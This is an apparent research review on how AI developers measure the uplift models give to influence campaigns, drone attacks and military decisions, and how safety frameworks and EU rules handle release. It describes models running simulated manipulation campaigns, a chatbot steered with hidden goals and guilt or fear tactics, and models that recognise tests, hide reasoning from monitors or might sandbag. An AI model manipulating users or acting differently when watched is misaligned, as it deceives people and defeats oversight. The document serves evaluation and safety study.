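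The field experiment offers little support for this so far. Participants had used the chatbot for a month before the persuasion began, and weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. People who trusted the chatbot changed their views more than those who didn't, by 0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, a helpful assistant that mentions basic income a few times in eight weeks isn't much like a friend. A proper test would need people to form a real attachment to a persona that later argues openly, which would be hard to do ethically.

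### Attention instead of belief

The broadest reply to the sceptics is that a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's mind. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. The stories claimed that President Zelenskyy and his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery.

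These stories are unusually easy to trace because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the weeks after. They counted the posts on X and Google searches that contained the story's keywords. They also used a language model to sort 40,000 posts about the couple by whether they implied corruption. The table shows the average starting level and the changes from it in percentage points.

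| Share of posts or searches about Zelenskyy | Before | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 (uncertain) |
| Posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 (uncertain) | −0.6 (uncertain) |
| Searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

In an average week, about 525,000 posts on X named the couple, so 7.6 per cent would be about 40,000 posts. The stories also seem to have added to talk of corruption instead of just replacing older accusations. Each increase lasted only a week, but Storm-1516 kept releasing new stories. Averaged over the 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about a tenth, or one extra post in every hundred.

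There is strong evidence that the stories caused the rise in their own keywords, since no other event would suddenly connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti. The evidence that they increased discussion of corruption in general is weaker, because that discussion also rises and falls with the news. The language model agreed with human coders on 73 per cent of a sample of posts and missed many that implied corruption. The study could not include stories that nobody noticed, so a typical attempt may do worse than these 11 did.

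Warren and colleagues didn't measure how much AI contributed. In their account, Storm-1516 spread its stories mainly through paid influencers. A French government investigation of 77 of the stories found no widespread use of bot networks, though NewsGuard lists AI personas and bot accounts among the campaign's methods. The effects were as large or larger when Warren and colleagues removed the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots. AI could make such stories cheaper to produce, but the campaign would still need people with real audiences to spread them.

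Russia's gains from the attention are less certain. In an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill said politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the yacht story soon after its release and argued against funding Ukraine. She may have opposed the funding anyway, and the researchers didn't test whether the stories changed any vote in Congress.

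## How is uplift measured before a model is released?

Nobody has used a model in a real campaign or battle before its release, so developers have to estimate its uplift from tests. The main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are automated benchmarks, probing by experts, simulations of the model's use and randomised trials with people. A risk model can then combine the results. The cheaper tests mostly measure what the model can do by itself, and only a trial directly measures how much more people can do with it.

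### Automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks graded by a program or another AI model. It produces a score, such as the percentage of tasks the tested model passes. Benchmarks are fast and repeatable, so developers can run the same tasks on every new model and track progress.

A model's score is precise only if the test has enough tasks. If a model passes 80 per cent of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 1,000 tasks, it is less than 3. Developers don't always disclose the number of tasks. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical report published with the model, omits the number of items in an internal test of how often the model makes things up. The article also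 describes "benchmaxxing", in which a company re-runs tests under different conditions to get the highest score. A company testing for a dangerous ability may prefer a low score, so readers need to know the conditions of those tests too.

Benchmarks also test a model without its user. A model may write good drone software that a beginner then installs wrongly, or it may fail at the last step of a task when a user could easily complete that step. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general ability, so a developer can present a general improvement as progress on safety.

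### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and rate what they get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a typical scale for uplift in biological and chemical weapons. A score of 0 means the model gave nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Experienced drone builders or targeting officers could rate a model in the same way, though they would probably disagree too.

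These ratings depend on what experts think people could do without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually stops once harmful text appears and rarely includes a comparison group with only a search engine. In one Anthropic exercise, five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise could not test this claim.

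### Simulations

A simulation uses software in place of the parts of the world that would be too expensive or dangerous to include. The war games in which models play national leaders are one example. Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 run two influence campaigns on simulated social media platforms, one meant to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and the other to inflame divisions within a country. The model opened accounts, posted and tracked the results over several simulated weeks. The simulation banned some accounts and limited how often others could post, as a real platform might.

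Anthropic ran each campaign eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the median scores for the two campaigns were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for the earlier Mythos 5. These scores come from a version with less training to refuse harmful requests. The finished model refused both campaigns.

The scores fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company judged the result inconclusive. The model had almost reached the maximum score, so the test could not distinguish it from a more capable one. Claude also played the social media users, and a simulated user's statement that it has changed its mind is weak evidence that a person would trust the same account or still hold the new view a month later.

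### Trials with people

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that trials with people should be central to safety testing because much of the harm would come from a person and a model working together. They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

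In an invented example, 20 per cent of people succeed without the AI, the AI alone succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and people using the AI succeed 35 per cent of the time. The uplift ratio is 35 divided by 20, or 1.75. Testing the AI alone shows that people add only 5 percentage points to its success rate. This matters because an attacker who barely needs people can make many more attempts.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it can be a poor guide to harm. In the earlier invented example of expected harm, the ratio was 4 for the novices and barely more than 1 for the state, yet the state caused far more added damage. The difference in percentage points is more useful than the ratio for estimating damage.

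Small groups can also make the ratio misleading. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model gives people a new ability. But if 5 per cent of people could succeed unaided, a control group of ten would still have no successes about 60 per cent of the time.

Few such trials exist for harmful tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, all of biological, chemical or cyber threats and none of robotics, military decisions or influence campaigns. Four did not report how many people took part, and the largest had 100 participants in four groups. The persuasion experiments with thousands of people show that large trials are possible.

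### Safe tasks as substitutes

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a safer task and hope the results also apply to the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, expertise and materials, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their worked example uses invented values. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is low because uplift on the safer task would then explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one.

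Two biology studies show how much the choice of task can matter. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners, found no significant effect on whether people completed the whole series of tasks. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off, and everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using language models.

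A similar gap probably exists in robotics. The reporter who used chatbots to try to build an attack drone found the software far easier than the hardware. A trial would have measured a large uplift if it ended when the code worked, but might have measured none if it required a successful flight.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of people depends mostly on how small a change the researchers want to detect. For a test that compares success rates in two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

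people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, so if a model had no effect, 5 per cent of trials would still appear to show one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the trial would detect a real change of the chosen size four times out of five.

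For a rise from 20 to 35 per cent, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 136 people in each group. If the rise is only to 25 per cent, a third as large, the last number falls to 0.0025 and each group needs about 1,090 people, eight times as many. The table also includes 95 per cent power, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend because missing a dangerous uplift could do more harm than a false alarm.

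| Success rate without AI | With AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 | 1,810 |
| 20% | 35% | 136 | 224 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 130 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 | 33 |

Samples this large are hard to reach with robots. In an experiment like Project Fetch, four people share a robot for a day, and each team counts as one result because its members work together. Detecting a rise from 20 to 35 per cent would take 272 teams, or 1,088 people, and 28 days of testing with ten robots. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent would take 8,720 people and 218 days with the same ten robots, even if none broke. An online persuasion experiment needs only a web page and a few minutes of each participant's time, which helps to explain why persuasion studies have thousands of participants and Project Fetch had eight.

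Researchers can run a trial with fewer people by measuring how long teams take instead of whether they succeed. If completion times typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 around the average, roughly a dozen teams in each group would be enough to detect a halving of completion time. But a team that never finishes has no completion time, and finishing sooner isn't the same as succeeding more often. For robotics, a sensible compromise might be to time many small steps with a few dozen teams and accept that the trial can detect only a large change in overall success.

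*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies should mainly aim to describe in detail how people use the AI, with measurements at many points, instead of running a single test of whether uplift occurred. In that study, volunteers with AI were misled when the model invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which a success rate alone would not have revealed. Such descriptions can show where a model helps or misleads people, but a small study can't show that uplift is low enough for a safe release.

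Vaccaro and colleagues accept that point about null results. They recommend that researchers set a limit on acceptable uplift in advance and then test whether the effect falls below it. They are less cautious in their example of a change worth detecting, which is a fivefold rise. A trial designed to detect a rise from 5 to 25 per cent with 95 per cent power needs only about 77 people in each group, but it would miss a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent nearly four times in five. If 20 per cent of people can succeed without AI, a fivefold rise would require everyone to succeed with it.

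Control groups can also get help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use chatbots after hours, and that people who know each other may share answers. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20 to 35 per cent, but a third of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 25 per cent, so the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 10. To detect this smaller difference, a trial would need 326 people in each group instead of 136.

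It is also nearly impossible to hide from participants whether they have an AI assistant. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of AI help in reproducing scientific results, all five participants had also co-written the paper, so they may have tried harder when they expected AI to help. The team published detailed logs of the sessions, so outsiders can look for signs of this.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

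Google DeepMind's March 2026 study of Gemini 3 Pro is the most detailed public example of a pre-release test for influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some of the results had already appeared in the model card.

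Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the opinion was about a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that could leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

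The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The other two groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In the explicit steering group, the researchers instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering group, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

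Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by counting replies that contained any of eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings or their own perception. Another language model did the counting, for the policy conversations only. It flagged cues in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering.

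The researchers measured efficacy by recording whether people's beliefs became much stronger in the direction the model or cards promoted, whether people changed sides, and whether they would act, for example by signing a petition, asking to see a financial adviser or giving up part of a small bonus. The table compares each AI group with the control group using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. In each cell, the first number is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks results that are compatible with no effect.

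| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief became much stronger | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Agreed to sign or seek advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Committed money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the number of replies with manipulative cues but did not significantly increase success. Among people who started on the other side, about 49 per cent changed sides under explicit steering, 46 per cent under non-explicit steering and 31 per cent with the cards. Most of the effect therefore came from talking with a model that had a hidden goal.

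One explanation is that facts and one-sided arguments accounted for most of the persuasion, as they seem to have done when models out-persuaded expert debaters. Manipulative tactics can also backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. But these are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because somebody is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the appeal and its failure.

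A smaller trial had a similar result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people advice from a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden harmful goal, or one with the same goal and a set of psychological tactics. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3 per cent with the hidden goal alone, and 41.5 per cent with the goal and the tactics. The trial was too small to rule out a modest added effect from the tactics, but it supports the idea that a hidden goal can be enough to steer people towards harmful choices.

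Propensity may still matter. In finance, beliefs became much stronger for 49 per cent of people under explicit steering and 42 per cent under non-explicit steering, a significant difference. But the researchers didn't count cues there, so nobody knows how much more often the model used them. The policy counts are also uncertain, because the model that counted cues was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples but only 57 per cent of difficult ones. If it made similar mistakes in both groups, the large difference between them is more reliable than either percentage.

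Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which a language model played the participant. Manipulative cues then appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. A developer that relied only on simulated users would have overestimated how often the model used these cues with real people.

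### The health result and the differences with India

The most surprising result was on health, where beliefs became much stronger for 58 per cent of people who read the cards but only 50 per cent of those who talked with the model under non-explicit steering. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made the conversations dull.

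Differences between the cards probably explain at least as much of the contrast between the two topics. The health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, such as "Worked in 2 hours!", while the finance cards contained analysts' arguments. The finance cards made beliefs much stronger for only 17 per cent of people. Under explicit steering, the model had this effect on 59 per cent of people in health and 49 per cent in finance, although its odds ratio was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance.

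Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to make commitments about health and policy, though their beliefs were less likely to become stronger. This is a good reason not to assume that results from one country apply in another. But the comparisons combined the experimental conditions, so they can't show whether the model's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India. The policies, funds and payments were also different in India.

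### The limits of invented stakes

The researchers made up the funds, supplements and charities, because real deception about savings or medicine would have been unethical, and they explained this to participants afterwards. But the experiment left out much of what protects people in ordinary life. Participants had only a few dollars at stake and couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up, whereas somebody investing a pension might check the fund, ask a relative or wait a week. The study could also underestimate the danger, because a real manipulator could lie freely, choose vulnerable people and continue for months.

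The study also defines success broadly. A person who moves money from a risky fund to a steady one after a sensible argument counts as a success for the model, even though the change may be good for them. The measure therefore captures persuasion in general rather than manipulation alone. The best available estimate of the added effect of manipulation is the difference between the two AI groups, which was often too small to detect.

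The study covers only part of the problem of influence operations. It tested a chatbot that tries to manipulate the person it is talking to. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude using a model to produce material for a wider campaign, as the Iranian operators did when they used ChatGPT to write articles under invented names. A test for that use would need to measure what a small team can publish and how many readers it reaches, with and without the model.

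### Combining the results in a risk model

No single test covers every step from a model's answer to a harmful outcome. A risk model links the steps, using test results where they exist and expert judgement elsewhere, to estimate the expected added harm. The CSIS article describes what such a model should take into account, comparing a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's money, skills, materials and connections to a ladder. A state starts with most of these resources, a novice has few, and AI adds some of the missing ones. To judge the danger, an evaluator has to know which resources the actor would still lack after AI has helped.

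Suppose an armed group has to complete four steps to attack with a converted drone. Without AI, its chance of success is 90 per cent for buying parts, 20 per cent for writing the software, 40 per cent for assembling a working machine and 70 per cent for flying it to the target. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of about 5 per cent. If a trial shows that a model raises success at writing the software to 80 per cent, the overall chance becomes about 20 per cent. With 40 attempts a year and $200,000 of damage from each successful attack, the model would add about $1.2 million of expected damage a year.

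If the chance of assembling the drone is really 10 per cent, the same improvement in software raises the overall chance only from about 1 to 5 per cent, and the added harm is about $300,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a different assumption about one untested step can change the estimate fourfold. The multiplication also assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. A group that writes good software may also be better at assembly, or it may be overconfident and damage its only drone.

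Repeating trials for every new AI model would be too slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that predicts the uplift ratio from benchmark scores. Evaluators would then run new trials mainly when the prediction exceeded a set limit. This could work once there are enough trials, but their review contains only nine numerical ratios, all from biology. Those ratios provide almost no evidence of how much more a model with a higher coding score would help a drone builder or a propagandist.

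### What makes an estimate too low or too high

Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out a model's full ability, makes estimates too low. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in red-teaming, uplift trials and some biology benchmarks, so it took several scores from the version with less safety training. Tools matter as much. Berman and colleagues found that a simple pointer greatly improved a model's control of a robot arm. But strong elicitation can overstate the danger from beginners, who may never think of the prompts and tools a specialist would use.

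Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model stated it was in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models did. A model that recognises a war game might recommend restraint there and threats in a real crisis. It could also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, though Anthropic found no case of this when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company.

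A model's written reasoning can reveal some of this awareness, but perhaps not all of it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and notes that it may not stay visible in what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. This problem is greatest for tests of propensity, because a model that completes a difficult task in a test of ability has that ability whether or not it recognised the test.

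An accurate estimate can become too low after release as people build better tools or combine the model with others. Results can also become a poor guide to newer models, as they did within ten months in Project Fetch. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners tested models from mid-2025, but its results came out in February 2026. A developer that relied on them for a model released in autumn 2026 would be using evidence more than a year old.

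The choice of baseline can make an uplift estimate too high or too low. A study can overestimate uplift if the control group can't use ordinary tools such as search engines, or if it reads dull cards while the other participants have a conversation. A study can underestimate uplift if the control group secretly uses the model, or if the researchers recruit experts when the likely users are beginners, who would gain more.

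The right baseline is especially hard to choose for military uses and large influence campaigns because states keep their capabilities secret. An estimate of uplift will be too high if the model only duplicates software an army already has, and too low if the army can combine the model with classified data, skilled staff and weapons that no outside tester has seen. The CSIS article notes that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, military systems or real crises. It recommends that the US government's AI testing centre work with the Defense Department and other agencies to develop separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. Such tests could use more realistic baselines, but the public might have to trust results that outside researchers couldn't check.

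## How do developers and regulators decide whether a model may be released?

In Europe and the United States, the company that builds a general-purpose model mostly decides for itself whether to release it. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they respond when a model comes close to posing one. Some laws now require these frameworks but let the companies set most of the thresholds. Influence is usually among the listed dangers, while robots and military decisions are missing.

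### One model's path through a framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the process from the first search for risks to the release decision. Version 3.1 came out in April 2026, and Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest in July.

When the company has trained a new leading model, its staff first identify the ways it could cause severe harm. They currently concentrate on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for models that speed up AI research or escape human control. In each area they define at least one critical capability level, the minimum ability a model would need to open a path to severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, though manipulation doesn't have one yet.

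Before a model's first release outside the company, testers run "early warning evaluations" based on specific scenarios. They try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that users would probably add. Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, because a model could improve before the next assessment. A later version gets a full new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

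Gemini 3 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Testers then gave it 13 tougher challenges that simulated complete attacks, and it solved none from start to finish. The company concluded that the model was below the critical level but kept its safeguards in place.

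The company can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it also lets the company relax a warning after a model has triggered it. Revising the assessment method can have a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not, after the company had recalibrated its assessments towards expected real-world harm.

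If a model does reach a critical level, the company has to protect the weights from theft and limit what users can do. It can limit users by training the model to refuse requests, monitoring conversations, closing accounts and verifying users' identities. Staff then assess the residual risk, which is what remains with these safeguards in place. They consider how well the safeguards withstand attack, how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what other public models can do.

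The last factor introduces a second baseline. Google DeepMind determines whether a model has reached a critical level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can also argue that another release adds little risk because a rival's model is just as capable and less protected. This marginal-risk reasoning can hide an increase in risk that builds up over successive releases.

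A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. Models below every threshold are exempt. For a highly manipulative model, the company might argue that the model refuses nearly all requests to deceive voters, that monitoring catches most people who get around the refusals, and that few of the rest could reach a large audience. A reviewer could challenge each claim, for example by showing that the monitoring works badly in Swahili.

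Finally, what the framework calls the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. There is no numerical limit, and Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. For misuse risks, the company requires this review of safeguards only before release to outsiders, so its own staff can use the model before the review. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new lower thresholds but calls the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. That criticism is fair, because a detailed process makes a decision easier to check only if somebody independent can see the evidence and object.

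### The threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if, when interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. It recommends less protection for the weights of such a model than for those of a model that could automate AI research, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

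The definition covers only people who interact with the model, so a model could greatly help a propaganda office write articles or letters and still fall below the threshold.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 610 participants before release, in an early part of the research that grew into its study of 10,101 people. Like the larger study, the test used cards as the comparison. The company reports that Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results were not near the alert threshold, and the company judged the model acceptable for release.

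This is good evidence that the model was more persuasive than a set of cards, but weak evidence that it was no more persuasive than its predecessor. At most 421 people talked with either model. Detecting a rise in success from 45 to 55 per cent takes about 390 people per group at the usual 80 per cent power, so the test would probably have missed a rise of 5 points. The company's discussion of the result gives no figure for the alert threshold, so readers cannot judge how close the model came to it.

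Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative cues more often than the earlier model, even when it was instructed only to help someone reach a decision. The company is monitoring this but bases its judgement mainly on whether manipulation works. That makes sense for misuse, since a malicious user will ask for manipulation anyway, but less sense for ordinary users, who would want to know if a chatbot tries to make them feel guilty without being told to.

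A model can also stay below the threshold and still argue for almost anything it is asked to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on the most extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, with no attempt needed to bypass its safeguards. Yet Google DeepMind's outside testers, who used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, had found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. The results may differ because the tests used different requests, or because a calm, well-argued case for an extremist group does not always look overtly harmful.

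Manipulation has since become a larger part of the company's assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on it, including independent testing, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and weapons, but none on manipulation.

### OpenAI's preference for monitoring

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main risks to test for. In April 2025 it removed the category from its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and left the problem to its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, includes the risk again as "harmful manipulation". Its definition is broader than Google DeepMind's because it explicitly covers influence operations and election interference.

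OpenAI handles manipulation differently from the other risks. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it describes three tiers of increasing ability and estimates the probability and severity of harm. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it may treat the model as if it had. It describes no tiers for manipulation, where it says its approach is at an early stage and measures such as monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. In November 2026 it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

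One reason to prefer monitoring is that a campaign's effect depends on accounts, editors and audiences that are hard to include in a test. OpenAI's investigators saw that the Russian campaign with the fake research centre owed most of its reach to people, which they couldn't have learned from a benchmark. Another reason is that many of the skills involved are ordinary. Nearly every current model would exceed a threshold for writing a plausible newspaper article, so the threshold wouldn't help anyone decide which models to hold back.

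But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun. The seven invented Iranian journalists had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI described the operation. Investigators who look for malicious customers may also miss a model that manipulates ordinary users without being told to, which a test before release can reveal. Such a test, for example an online study with 610 people, costs little compared with building a leading model.

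Developers can't monitor conversations with open-weight models that other people run, such as the models behind the agent-run campaigns of September 2026. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, including the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of such models can act on test results only before they publish the weights.

Google DeepMind's policy doesn't fully solve this problem, because the company can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Tests by either company would not have stopped the September campaigns, which used other developers' models. Still, OpenAI's argument is much stronger for campaigns run through ChatGPT than for open weights or for manipulation within a conversation.

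### What other developers test

Other developers' policies differ mostly in how they treat influence operations. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tests models from many developers and sorts them into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow result calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red result calls for a halt.

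| Developer | Influence or manipulation | Robotics | Military decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold, trials with people | No threshold, separate safety tests for robot models | No category |
| OpenAI | Listed without tiers, relies mainly on monitoring | No category | No category |
| Anthropic | Threshold, simulated campaigns | No threshold, separate research such as Project Fetch | No category |
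| Meta (2025) | No category | No category | No category |
| xAI | Assessed under its safety framework | No category | No category |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Persuasion tests | No category | No category |

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at influencing people. Google DeepMind found that its model was also effective, but placed it well below the alert threshold. The tests and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a finding such as "more persuasive than the baseline" can lead to extra safeguards or to none, depending on where the developer sets the threshold.

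### Why robots and military decisions are missing

The size of the harm may partly explain why robotics is missing. OpenAI concentrates on severe harm, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One converted drone rarely does that much harm, even if thousands of them do far more over a year. But size can't explain why military decisions are missing, since bad advice in a nuclear crisis could contribute to millions of deaths.

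Developers mostly look for malicious users and uncontrollable models, which better explains why their frameworks have no threshold for military decisions. Neither is present when an authorised officer asks an obedient model to rank targets. Developers that sell to armed forces also have a commercial reason to avoid a threshold that could block those sales, although there is no direct evidence that this influenced the frameworks.

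Testing is also difficult. Robot trials are expensive, and the developer of a general model may not know which robot a customer will connect it to. Military tests may need classified data. But OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on its list of risks while conceding that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Secrecy alone is therefore a poor reason to leave out military decisions.

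Some tests would take little effort. For example, a developer could run the same simulated crises on every new model and report whether it recommends force more often than the previous one. Developers have less excuse for skipping this basic comparison than for skipping large robot trials.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence or prior approval. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

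Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework has the same four categories, which suggests that the legal list affects what companies choose to cover. The Code's description of manipulation includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Act separately bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

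Signatories to the Code commit to evaluating the model for each systemic risk they identify, using state-of-the-art methods, and to giving the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the public summary of its policy under the Code, so its preference for monitoring over tests may be hard to reconcile with the commitment to evaluate each risk. The Code does let a company use other criteria when capability tiers don't suit a risk, so OpenAI could defend its lack of tiers more easily than a lack of tests.

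The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator can now challenge a company's conclusion that its model is safe enough, but only after release.

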